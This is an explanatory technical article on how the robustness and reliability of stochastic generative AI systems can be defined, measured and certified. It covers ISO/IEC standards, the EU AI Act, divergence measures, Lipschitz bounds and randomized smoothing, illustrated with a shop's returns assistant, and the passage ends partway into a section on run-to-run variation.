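# Robustness and reliability of stochastic AI systems: how they are defined and measured

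## What do robustness and reliability mean for a system whose output varies?

A technical system is robust if a small change to its input or parts causes only a bounded change in what it does. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions. Both ideas predate artificial intelligence, and engineers developed them largely for machines and conventional software, where the same input normally gives the same result. Generative AI systems, which produce text, code or images on request, can give different results for the same input. A chatbot can also change its answer when a customer rewords the question, and an answer that was right last month can become wrong because the facts have changed. Calling such a system robust or reliable first requires deciding what those words mean when the output can vary even if nothing else changes.

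### From an input to a draw

A generative model turns an input x into a probability distribution over possible outputs, P(y | x), and then draws one output y from that distribution. A language model does this by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment of text (a token), drawing one, adding it to the text so far and repeating. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the input and the tokens before it. The input is everything the model receives, including the user's question, the developer's instructions and any documents that a search step has fetched.

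A stochastic system can give different outputs to the same input. Its output distribution is the probability of each possible output for a given input. Apart from small numerical effects in the hardware, this distribution stays the same unless the model or the input changes. Outputs vary between runs because each run draws separately from the same distribution.

Suppose an online shop's assistant is asked how long customers have to return goods, and the correct answer is 30 days. The assistant answers "30 days" in 90% of runs and "14 days" in the other 10%. A tester who asks once will probably see the right answer and learn very little about the other 10%. Consistency is agreement between repeated runs on an identical input, and here two runs agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An assistant that answered "14 days" every time would be perfectly consistent but would misinform every customer.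 Even with 90% accuracy on each answer, at least one error becomes likely as more customers ask. If 20 customers ask and each answer is an independent draw, the chance that all 20 get the right period is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

### The definitions side by side

Much of the official wording comes from joint standards of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines AI vocabulary, and the draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025) builds on it to cover statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a proposal for technical specification TS 25570, collects definitions of reliability from several existing standards, including TS 5723. The web page *Reliability* gives the wording of ISO/IEC 25010, a quality model for software in general.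 A reference entry on AI, also titled *Reliability*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, takes the classical engineering definition from a 2014 article by Gurpreet Kaur and Kailash Bahl.

| Term and origin | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | the ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" | which circumstances, which measure of performance, how large a drop is tolerable |
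| Reliability, ISO/IEC 22989 | "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" | whose intention, how much variation, over what period |
| Reliability, ISO/IEC TS 5723 | the ability to "perform as required, without failure", over a given time interval and under given conditions | what the requirement is, and how to put a number on an ability |
| Reliability, ISO/IEC 25010 | the degree to which a system "performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time" | what "degree" measures |
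| Reliability, classical software engineering, in Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues | the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment | what counts as a failure, and the unit of time |

No finite set of tests covers "any circumstances", so robustness as worded can't be fully tested. 24029-3 treats it as a general goal that covers several narrower properties. It requires an organisation to document the intended domain of use, meaning the range of inputs for which it built the system, and to state whether it is assessing unusual conditions inside that domain or conditions outside it. In its example of a speech recogniser for the German of Germany, background noise from a poor microphone tests robustness inside the domain, and Austrian German tests it outside. A more modest and common definition, that a model is robust when small changes in input cause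 small changes in output, is also hard to test. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) ask what counts as a small change in input and which output the definition refers to.

The short definition of reliability in ISO/IEC 22989 gives no time period or number, so it cannot settle whether an assistant that is right nine times in ten is reliable. A later clause of the standard ties reliability to giving the required predictions, recommendations and decisions "consistently correctly" during operation, which at least excludes the assistant that always answers "14 days". The people planning TS 25570 evidently found the short definition not detailed enough to measure reliability. The outline that preceded their proposal, ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (August 2024), keeps that definition and adds a "reliability level", a measure of failure-free operation for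 a specified period under stated conditions.

The main reference in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ISO/IEC reports that the framework makes "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness. The framework is chiefly a guide to organisation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and adds that a reliability claim still needs measured results for the exact configuration in use.

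The classical definition suits a stochastic system best of those in the table, because it is already a probability. Its three elements are failure, time and environment. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues point out that time can be measured in units other than hours, such as the number of calls to an algorithm, the miles a car has driven or the length of a conversation. This amount of use is called exposure, and its natural unit for the returns assistant is one customer request. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues also identify a weakness in applying the definition to AI. A failure in conventional software is a departure from the user's requirements, but an AI system often has no clear specification.

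### Is robustness a part of reliability?

ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, classifies robustness as part of reliability, alongside maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. This makes sense if reliability means doing the job under whatever conditions apply. In the general software model, reliability already includes fault tolerance, the ability to operate as intended despite hardware or software faults, and a misspelt question disturbs a system much as a failed disk does. An assistant that gives a customer the wrong return period because the customer made a typing error has not done its job.

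Other authors distinguish robustness from reliability. In *Robustness*, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues use the term only for harsh conditions such as attacks, perturbations and human mistakes. They use reliability for failure under normal operation, wear and obsolescence, with an emphasis on time. The distinction has a practical basis, since an engineer tests robustness by deliberately creating abnormal conditions and reliability by observing ordinary use for long enough.

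ISO/IEC takes two positions on whether a reliability assessment covers robustness and correctness. The proposal for TS 25570 lists robustness as part of reliability, but states that a reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is robust or factually correct. Yet in one sample case, the ISO/IEC outline counts it as a reliability failure when an AI agent proposes overlapping or otherwise incorrect meetings. These positions are compatible only if someone decides beforehand that an incorrect meeting is a failure, so that the assessment can count failures without judging facts.

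Separating robustness from reliability is more useful for measurement, because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a tester gives the returns assistant fifty rewordings of the question, some with typing errors, and it answers "30 days" between 89% and 91% of the time for each one. The assistant is robust to rewording by any ordinary standard, but it is also unreliable, since about one customer in ten gets the wrong period however they phrase the question.

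Suppose the shop now replaces the text box with a button that always sends the same sentence, and the assistant answers that sentence correctly in 99,999 out of 100,000 runs. If a thousand customers press the button, the chance that they all get correct answers is about 99%. If the shop then brings back the text box and the share of correct answers falls to 70%, the assistant was reliable under the narrow conditions of the button but not robust to a change in them.

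### The same answer, or an equally good one

"Robust" has two meanings, and a system can easily be robust in one sense but not the other. Both concern perturbations, which are small, specified changes to the input or the model, such as a rewording, a typing error or a rounding of the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Robustness of output means that a perturbation changes the output distribution by no more than a stated amount. Robustness of performance means that accuracy or task success stays within a stated margin under perturbation.

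The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations", and sensitivity as the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood when the input varies. Sensitivity also covers variation in the model's confidence. The term is a little awkward, since in everyday speech a sensitive system is the opposite of a robust one.

Neither term applies unchanged to a stochastic system. Even without a perturbation, two runs of the returns assistant on the same question disagree 18% of the time, so its output is not invariant. If a tester ran the original question once and a reworded one once and got different answers, they could not tell whether the rewording or random variation caused the difference. For such a system, stability has to mean that a perturbation leaves the output distribution the same, and sensitivity has to mean that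 it shifts the distribution by no more than a set amount, which requires a mathematical distance between distributions.

On a single question whose right answer does not change, robustness of output guarantees robustness of performance. If at most 3 percentage points of probability move between answers, the share of right answers cannot change by more than 3 points. But robust performance does not guarantee robust output. If a rewording leaves "30 days" at 90% and turns every "14 days" into "60 days", accuracy does not change even though a tenth of the probability has moved. This change matters to the shop because a customer who believes the limit is 60 days may miss the deadline, whereas one who believes it is 14 days only hurries to the post office. Averages over many questions can hide even more. If a perturbation makes five answers in a test of a hundred wrong and five others right, the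 score stays the same even though ten answers have changed.

Sometimes a small edit to the input should change the output. If the shop allows only 14 days for opened goods, adding "I have opened the box" to the question should produce a different answer. Where the method calls for it, 24029-3 recommends that an assessor specify in advance whether the system should keep its output unchanged or adjust it within a limit. One of its examples is a program that rates the sentiment of a text. Swapping two neighbouring letters should not change the program's output, but adding a positive phrase at the end should raise its confidence in a positive rating, or at least not lower it beyond a threshold.

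### What a claim has to name

The claim "this assistant is robust" cannot be tested without more information. Tamponi and colleagues split the missing information into "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that has to hold steady, and "robustness to what", the perturbations that the system has to withstand. They compare two published studies in which neural networks detect disease in medical images, one for kidney cancer on tissue slides and one for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Researchers in both studies measured robustness by comparing the same kind of score before and after a perturbation. The kidney researchers used six deliberate attacks on the images, each at three strengths, while the tuberculosis researchers trained on Chinese data and tested on American data. The word "robust" would fit a good result in either study, but a good result in one would give a hospital no reason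 to expect a good result in the other.

A robustness claim also needs a tolerance, set before the result is known. Under the draft 24029-3, an assessor who measures the drop in performance sets a threshold beforehand, based on the task and the context of use, and calls the system robust on that property only if the measured drop is smaller than the threshold. Without this rule, a developer could measure a drop of six points and then decide that six points is acceptable.

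Pan and colleagues require a reliability claim to include a definition of failure, an operational envelope (the users, inputs, tools and adverse conditions it covers) and evidence. Average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, does not provide these. It measures what a system can do and is not tied to a period of time.

Changing the definition of failure can change a system's measured failure rate more than improving the model does. Suppose the assistant correctly answers "30 days" in 90% of runs, replies "please ask our staff" in 8% and answers "14 days" in 2%. Its failure rate is 10% if every reply other than "30 days" counts as a failure, and 2% if referrals to staff are acceptable. Pan and colleagues would count a referral as reliable behaviour when the system has detected that it lacks support for a conclusion. But they are stricter than most about reasoning, and treat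 a right answer after invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning. That standard is sensible for a maintenance assistant whose steps a technician will follow, though a shop that wants customers to get the right number of days may reasonably not adopt it.

Conditions matter because some inputs are harder than others. If the assistant is right 95% of the time on ordinary goods and 85% on sale items, and customers ask about the two equally often, it is right in 90% of cases. In January, when 80% of questions are about sale items, the figure drops to 87%, although the model has not changed. A system's usage profile is the share of each kind of input it receives. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 treats a change in this profile as a matter of robustness, and gives the example of a recogniser that receives 80% male voices when the intended domain has equal numbers of men and women. A reliability engineer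 would call the same event a change in operating conditions. Either description works as long as the claim includes the usage profile.

Reliability also depends on the period over which it is measured. If the assistant handles each request correctly 90% of the time, it has a 12% chance of getting through 20 requests without an error. To have a 99% chance of getting through a thousand, it could be wrong no more than about once in 100,000 requests. The ISO/IEC outline describes a company that built a business-rule engine into a banking product after extensive testing by developers and users. When the product's reliability was later measured, the probability of running for one hour without failure was 10⁻⁸. The company set a target of an 85% probability of running for 24 hours without failure. A statistical model indicated 45 further potential failures, which engineers located and fixed. The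 outline does not identify the bank or include the data, and the first figure is hard to believe, since at a constant rate it implies about 18 failures an hour in a product that had passed its tests. The case still illustrates that a product can pass extensive testing and be unreliable.

With the gaps filled, the shop could make two claims that others could check. The robustness claim would be that, for each of fifty listed rewordings, the share of runs answering "30 days" is at most 3 percentage points lower than for the original question. The reliability claim would be that, over 1,000 requests with the mix of questions that customers asked last March, the probability that no customer gets a wrong return period is at least 99%. This second claim is specific enough to be true or false, although estimating such a probability from limited data is a separate problem.

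Both claims can become outdated. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence is valid only while conditions remain materially the same, and that a change to the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow calls for a retest of the affected parts. The change can come from outside, as in another sample case in the TS 25570 outline, where a system uses a commercial language model through an online interface and always receives the latest version. Newer versions had performed better in the system's field, but some caused failures because their output no longer had the format the rest of the system needed. The facts can also change, and if the shop cut its period to 14 days, the unchanged assistant would be right in 10% of runs.

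### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes robustness a legal duty without specifying these details. The duty applies to high-risk systems, which include some used in health care, education, employment and law enforcement but would not normally include a shop's returns assistant. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems, and must resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate them. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare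 a level of robustness.

Under the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The article sets no metric or threshold, and the Commission's task is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. The article does not use the word "reliability". Its closest requirement is consistent performance, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that neither the Act nor the prevailing standards define consistency. It adds that assessors in practice look at how accuracy or robustness scores vary over time. This differs from measuring whether repeated runs agree. An assistant that is right in exactly 90% of runs every month would count as perfectly consistent over time, even if repeated runs of the same task gave different answers.

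These duties do not apply yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety legislation. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). One reason given in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is that the standards meant to give providers technical solutions for meeting their obligations were delayed.

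The two ISO/IEC documents closest to the subject are unfinished in the latest available listings. StandICT.eu's undated register entry, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, lists the robustness document as a draft international standard. BSI, the British standards body, issued that draft on 2 February 2026 (*BS ISO/IEC 24029-3*, 2026), and its Finnish counterpart, SFS, took comments until 6 April. StandICT.eu's *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, also undated, lists TS 25570 as a working draft, which is an earlier stage. The project plan in the 2024 proposal runs to May 2027, about half a year before Article 15 begins to apply to the uses in Annex III.

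## How can a bounded change be defined when the output is random, and can it be proved?

A system's output is robust if perturbations shift its distribution by no more than a set limit. A testable definition must specify which perturbations the system has to withstand, how to measure the distance between distributions, and the largest distance allowed. Such a definition is fairly easy to write, but proving that a language model meets it has so far been possible only for narrow tasks.

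Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, take the set to be all inputs x′ within a distance ε of the original input x. In their definition a model is robust at x if

D(P(· | x), P(· | x′)) ≤ δ for every x′ in the set,

where D is the distance between the two output distributions and δ is the limit. The set can also be a plain list. For the returns assistant it could be the fifty rewordings of the question, with δ = 0.03. The definition covers one input, so a claim about a whole system also has to state the share of inputs for which it holds.

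### Distances between output distributions

Suppose a rewording moves "30 days" from 90% of answers to 70%, and "14 days" from 10% to 30%. Let P be the distribution for the original question and Q the distribution for the reworded one. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)| = ½ (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20

Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any group of answers, so limiting it limits how much any pass-or-fail measure, including accuracy, can differ between P and Q.

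The Kullback-Leibler divergence takes answers drawn from P and averages the logarithm of the ratio between their two probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116 nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives 0.154 nats, so an assessor has to state the direction. The divergence is infinite if the rewording eliminates an answer that the original question could produce. Moving "30 days" from 90% to 89% gives only 0.0005 nats, less than a two-hundredth of the value for a 20-point shift. Hiremath and Hiremath assume that the change in a model's average loss is at most a fixed multiple of the divergence, and they claim this for a broad family of divergences. The assumption holds for total variation but fails for Kullback-Leibler, because halving a small shift cuts the divergence to about a quarter. Pinsker's inequality,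 TV ≤ √(KL/2), safely converts the divergence into a bound on total variation, which here is 0.24 against a true value of 0.20.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, unlike the KL divergence, is symmetric and always finite. It averages the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint M = ½(P + Q), giving ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M). In the example it is 0.032 nats, and it can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

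Unlike these measures, the Wasserstein distance takes account of how different two answers are. It requires a chosen distance between individual answers, and is the least total movement, probability multiplied by distance, that turns P into Q. If the distance between answers is measured in days, the rewording moves 0.20 of the probability by 16 days, so the Wasserstein distance is 3.2 days. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) mentions an equivalent definition in terms of Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input. It follows that if a wrong answer costs the shop at most €1 more for each extra day of error, the rewording changes the average cost by at most €3.20.

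| What the rewording does | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler (nats) | Jensen-Shannon (nats) | Wasserstein (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" falls from 90% to 70% and "14 days" rises from 10% to 30% | 0.20 | 0.116 | 0.032 | 3.2 |
| "30 days" stays at 90% and every "14 days" becomes "60 days" | 0.10 | infinite | 0.069 | 4.6 |
| "30 days" becomes "thirty days" and "14 days" becomes "fourteen days" | 1.00 | infinite | 0.693 | 0 |

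The measures rank these rewordings differently. The change to "60 days" is half as large as the drop to 70% by total variation, but larger by Wasserstein distance. A change of spelling, which no customer would mind, has the highest possible total variation.

### The worst case and the average

The definition above limits how much the output distribution can change under the worst perturbation in the set. Hiremath and Hiremath also define distributional sensitivity, which is the mean of D(P(· | x), P(· | x′)) over perturbations x′ drawn from a chosen probability distribution. They prefer this average because a tester can estimate it by sampling, and because they consider typical behaviour more informative about failures in ordinary use.

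The average and maximum shifts can differ a great deal. If 49 of the fifty rewordings shift the assistant's distribution by 0.005 and one shifts it by 0.50, the average is about 0.015, so the assistant meets a limit of 0.03 on average but not in the worst case. The average is a reasonable measure if customers' phrasings resemble the chosen distribution of rewordings. It is a poor guide if an attacker is looking for the bad phrasing, or if one group of customers, such as people translating from the same foreign language, uses it all the time.

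An average also depends on the mix of perturbations. Hiremath and Hiremath's default is 50% paraphrases, 30% small edits such as synonyms and punctuation, and 20% rewordings found by a search for large shifts. Suppose these shift the assistant's distribution by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, giving an average of 0.071. If the tester leaves out the rewordings found by search and keeps the other two types in proportion, the average falls to 0.014 with no change to the assistant. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that no mix suits every use.

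A small average change does not show that the worst-case change is small. In their main theorem, Hiremath and Hiremath replace the maximum with the average in an upper bound on worst-case risk, which is invalid because the average can be smaller than the maximum. Testing only a sample of rewordings is also insufficient, because the largest shift in the sample can be smaller than the largest shift in the whole set. With a fixed list, a tester can check every rewording, but estimating each distance from a limited number of runs still introduces error.

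Making a system worse is also an easy way to achieve a small distance. An assistant that always answers "14 days" has a distance of zero for every rewording. If the shop's assistant answered half of all questions by tossing a coin between "30 days" and "14 days", the shift from 90% to 70% would become a shift from 70% to 60%. Its sensitivity would halve, but many more customers would get the wrong answer. Any limit on how much the output may change therefore needs an accuracy requirement as well.

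### Letters and meaning

Edit distance, the number of letters or words changed between two inputs, is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of difference in meaning. "Can I return shoes I have worn?" and "Can I return shoes I have not worn?" differ by one short word but should get different answers. "What is your returns window?" and "How long do I have to send this back?" share almost no words but should get the same answer. A perturbation set based on edit distance would include the first pair and leave out the second.

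Hiremath and Hiremath instead require that a perturbation leave the intended meaning essentially unchanged, and they treat this as a property of the perturbation, separate from the model under test. They generate paraphrases with another model and check that the correct answer stays the same. For rewordings found by search, they compare embeddings, vectors of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The definition therefore depends on how good those checks are. If the checks miss an added "not", a correct change of answer counts as a failure. The measure also doesn't detect cases where the meaning changes and the answer wrongly stays the same.

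The same problem affects outputs, as the "thirty days" row of the table shows. Total variation, Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon treat two strings with the same meaning as different outcomes. For the returns question, a short program can fix this by extracting the number of days from each answer and grouping the answers by it. Grouping never increases these three measures, but it can hide changes. If one group holds both "30 days" and "30 days, unopened goods only", the measures will not detect a rewording that makes the assistant drop the condition.

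Long answers need grouping even more. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) measures the spread of a next-token distribution by its effective number of options, the exponential of its entropy. A 500-token answer with only 1.1 effective options at each position has 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰, effective variants. Two runs will almost never produce the same string, so comparing raw strings is useless. The alternative is a Wasserstein distance based on the distance in meaning between whole answers, but that needs a trustworthy measure of meaning, which is the same difficulty again. Hiremath and Hiremath test their measure on question answering and classification and leave open-ended text for later work.

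### Small changes over a long answer

Language models produce text token by token, so a limit on the change at each token has to be converted into a limit for the whole text. Suppose rewording a question changes every next-token distribution by at most 0.001 in total variation, given the same text so far. If answers to the two versions are generated side by side, with the random draws matched so that the tokens agree as often as possible, each next token agrees with probability at least 0.999 while the texts are still identical. The chance that all 500 tokens of an answer agree is then at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so the total variation between the two distributions of answers is at most about 0.39. To keep this bound below 0.03, the change per token would have to stay below about 0.00006.

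Some rewordings reach the worst-case limit of 0.39. If the reworded question gives every position a 0.001 chance of a token that never occurs with the original question, 39% of the new texts contain at least one such token, and the total variation equals that fraction.

Most shifts are milder. Suppose instead that each position has two possible tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rewording changes these to 89.9% and 10.1%. The total variation per token is again 0.001. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.0000055 nats per token, which adds up to 0.0028 nats over all 500 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation for the whole text is at most 0.037, about a tenth of the worst case. This is a good reason to report Kullback-Leibler divergence per token, even though total variation is easier to interpret for whole answers.

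### Always choosing the likeliest token

Developers can remove the randomness by making the model choose the most likely token every time. Repeated runs then produce the same output, apart from small numerical effects, but the output can become far more sensitive to perturbations.

A language model gives each possible token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the assistant has written "You have" and the scores for "30" and "14" are 2.000 and 1.999, while every other token scores far lower. The probabilities are 50.025% and 49.975%. Rewording the question lowers the score for "30" to 1.998, which swaps the two probabilities. If the assistant draws its tokens at random, the total variation at this step is 0.0005. If it always takes the most likely token, the total variation is 1, because every run on the original question continues with "30" and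 every run on the reworded one continues with "14", and the rest of the text then depends on which token was chosen.

When one answer has a clear lead, always choosing the likeliest token can hide a change in the probabilities. For example, if a single token decides between "30 days" and "14 days", the output is still "30 days" after its probability falls from 90% to 70%.

The size of the jump comes from the selection rule, since softmax itself is quite smooth. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that when the scores change, the softmax probabilities change by at most half as much, with both changes measured as vector lengths. Earlier papers had given a factor of 1 instead of 1/2. Many systems divide the scores by a temperature, T, before applying softmax, which makes the factor 1/(2T). As T approaches zero, the system approaches always choosing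 the most likely token, and the factor grows without limit.

### Proof by Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound guarantees that a function's output changes by at most K times the change in its input. The smallest K for which this is true is the function's Lipschitz constant. If K is known for the function that computes the scores, it can be used to certify the top choice. Luo and colleagues state that if the top score leads the next one by m, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2 K) can change which comes first. The √2 accounts for one score falling while the other rises. For K = 10, this protected radius is 0.14 when the lead is 2, and 0.00007 when the lead is 0.001, as in the near-tie above.

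A useful K is hard to find. A network is a chain of layers, and multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound for the whole chain. If 32 layers each have a constant of 2, the product is about 4.3 billion, and a lead of 2 protects only against perturbations shorter than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true constant may be much smaller, but Kim and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible at scale) even for simple networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes global bounds of this kind as very loose for expressive networks.

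Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention, a standard component of the transformers behind most large language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, and softmax computes the weights from dot products between them. In the one-dimensional version of the proof, token i gives token j a weight proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a is a fixed number. When xᵢ is zero, all the weights are equal and the output is the plain average. A small change in xᵢ then shifts weight towards the values at one end of the range, and the output changes at a rate of a times the variance of the values, plus 1/N for N tokens. With a = 1, the rate is 67 for three tokens at 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for tokens at 0, 100 and −100. Because the values can be spread arbitrarily widely,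 no K is large enough for every input.

A bound is still possible for the inputs that a model actually receives. Kim and colleagues point out that attention has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a fixed range. Luo and colleagues review such local bounds, and one of the tighter ones grows roughly with the square root of the text's length and the square of the norm of the input vectors. With weight matrices of norm 1 and a text of 1,000 tokens, the bound for a single attention layer is about 122 if the inputs have a norm of up to 1, and about 11,000 if they have a norm of up to 10. When layers are stacked, their bounds are multiplied together.

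Another option is to change the architecture. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product in attention with a squared distance and make two of the weight matrices equal. The resulting bound doesn't depend on the size of the inputs, but it still grows with the length of the text. They built a character-level language model with this attention. Such a bound covers only models that use the redesigned component, and Luo and colleagues still describe constraining the Lipschitz constant of transformers as an open research problem.

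A language model turns each token into a vector before the first layer, so replacing one word with another moves the input by a fixed distance. If the protected radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other word, the certificate is valid but covers no rewording.

### Proof by randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's internals. Cohen and colleagues start with any classifier f, a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, run f on each noisy copy, and return the class that comes up most often. This voting procedure is a new classifier, g. If the top class has probability p_A under the noise and the next has probability p_B, then g returns the same class for every perturbation shorter than

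R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. With two classes this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If p_A were 0.7, the radius would be only 0.26.

The proof is based on the worst case among classifiers that return the top class with probability p_A at the original input. For a perturbation of length d, this is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Its probability of returning the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and every other classifier in the group has at least that probability. In the example, the probability is therefore at least 75% after a perturbation of 0.3. The bound falls to 50% at 0.64, where the vote could change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities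 alone.

The theorem allows f to be random, which suits a stochastic system, but the guarantee applies only to g. The original f, run once on the clean input, may still change its answer after a tiny perturbation. If a shop certified a voting version of its assistant and then deployed the ordinary one, the guarantee would not cover the answers its customers receive.

The probabilities p_A and p_B also have to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each input and accepted at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, took 110 seconds.

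More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. At a radius of 0.5, the best of their systems gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of images and had an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, the best system had figures of 12% and 44%. A perturbation of length 1 could change a single pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255. These were strong results in 2019, when no other certified method worked on ImageNet.

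### Smoothing for text

Randomized smoothing does not require Gaussian noise, which makes little sense for words. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the method by basing the guarantee on a distance between two distributions of noisy inputs. Total variation is a sufficient distance for a simple text version.

Suppose a program sorts customers' messages into those that ask for a refund and those that do not. Before each run, a mask hides each word independently with probability 0.8, and the program takes a vote over many runs. If someone changes one word, the mask hides it with probability 0.8, and the program then receives the same text as before. The change can therefore shift the probability of either answer by at most 0.20. If "refund" had 90% of the votes, it keeps at least 70% and still wins. Changing two words can shift the probability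 by at most 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, which leaves at least 54%. With three changed words, the guaranteed share drops to 41%, which is less than half, so the result is no longer guaranteed.

This proof holds for any program and any choice of words. Its weakness is that it also covers words that reverse the meaning. It guarantees the same label for "I do want a refund" and "I don't want a refund", so one of them must be labelled wrongly. *CluCERT* (2025) narrows the noise by masking some words and replacing others with words of similar meaning before the vote. This is closer to what a user would want, but it again depends on someone's measure of similarity, and the certificate still applies to a class label.

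Free text is much harder to certify. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons: smoothing is defined for classification, not generation, and it needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. At 100,000 runs of 500 tokens each, certifying one question would take 50 million tokens. Grouping complete answers into a few classes would let the theorem apply, but it would certify only the class. The paper extends smoothing to generative models that take both images and text, and it studies how far the number of samples can be reduced. Its result covers only perturbations of the image, so a user who rewords the question has no guarantee.

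### Estimating the probability of a violation

If a proof isn't feasible, a tester can estimate how often a perturbation violates the limit. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 calls this statistical reliability engineering. The tester sets a critical probability in advance, draws perturbations from a chosen distribution, and accepts the network as robust around an input if the estimated probability of a violation is below that level.

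If one rewording in a million breaks the limit, a tester using plain sampling needs about a million rewordings to expect one violation. Multi-level splitting, one of the methods in the draft, approaches the violation in stages. The tester might score each rewording by how small it makes the lead of "30 days", keep the worst tenth, make random variations of those, and repeat. If the sixth stage reaches the violation, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 rewordings per stage, that takes about 6,000 rewordings. For a stochastic system, the tester must run each rewording many times, unless they can read the probabilities directly from the model.

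The draft calls such methods "not sound", meaning they give no guarantee, although they can explore the whole input space and produce counter-examples. The search can miss a cluster of violations that its stages never approach. The estimate also depends on the distribution of perturbations, as average sensitivity does. If the distribution is uniform over ten million rewordings, a violation probability of one in a million still leaves ten rewordings that break the limit, any one of which is enough for an attacker. The draft recommends a related method, which estimates a local Lipschitz constant from samples, only for comparing models.

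For the returns assistant, the strongest claim the shop can realistically check is the one about its fifty listed rewordings. If the shop runs the model itself and a single token decides the answer, it can read that token's probability for each rewording and compute all fifty distances directly, up to small numerical effects. This requires no theorem about transformers, but the result does not extend to rewordings outside the list.

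## How much do answers vary when nothing has been changed?

Suppose a tester asks the returns assistant the original question ten times and a reworded version ten times, and counts the correct answers. Even if the rewording has no effect and every answer has a 90% chance of being right, the two counts will differ in 69% of such tests, and by at least two in 24%. A tester who saw scores of 10 and 8 could easily conclude that the rewording had lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. To avoid this mistake, the tester first has to measure how much identical runs vary.

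### Sampling, rounding and other people's traffic

The obvious source of variation is deliberate sampling, which developers control with the temperature, the number that divides a model's scores before softmax. If one token decides between "30 days" and "14 days", and "14 days" has a 10% chance at a temperature of 1, that chance falls to 1.2% at 0.5 and rises to 25% at 2. At temperature zero the system always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs should be identical.

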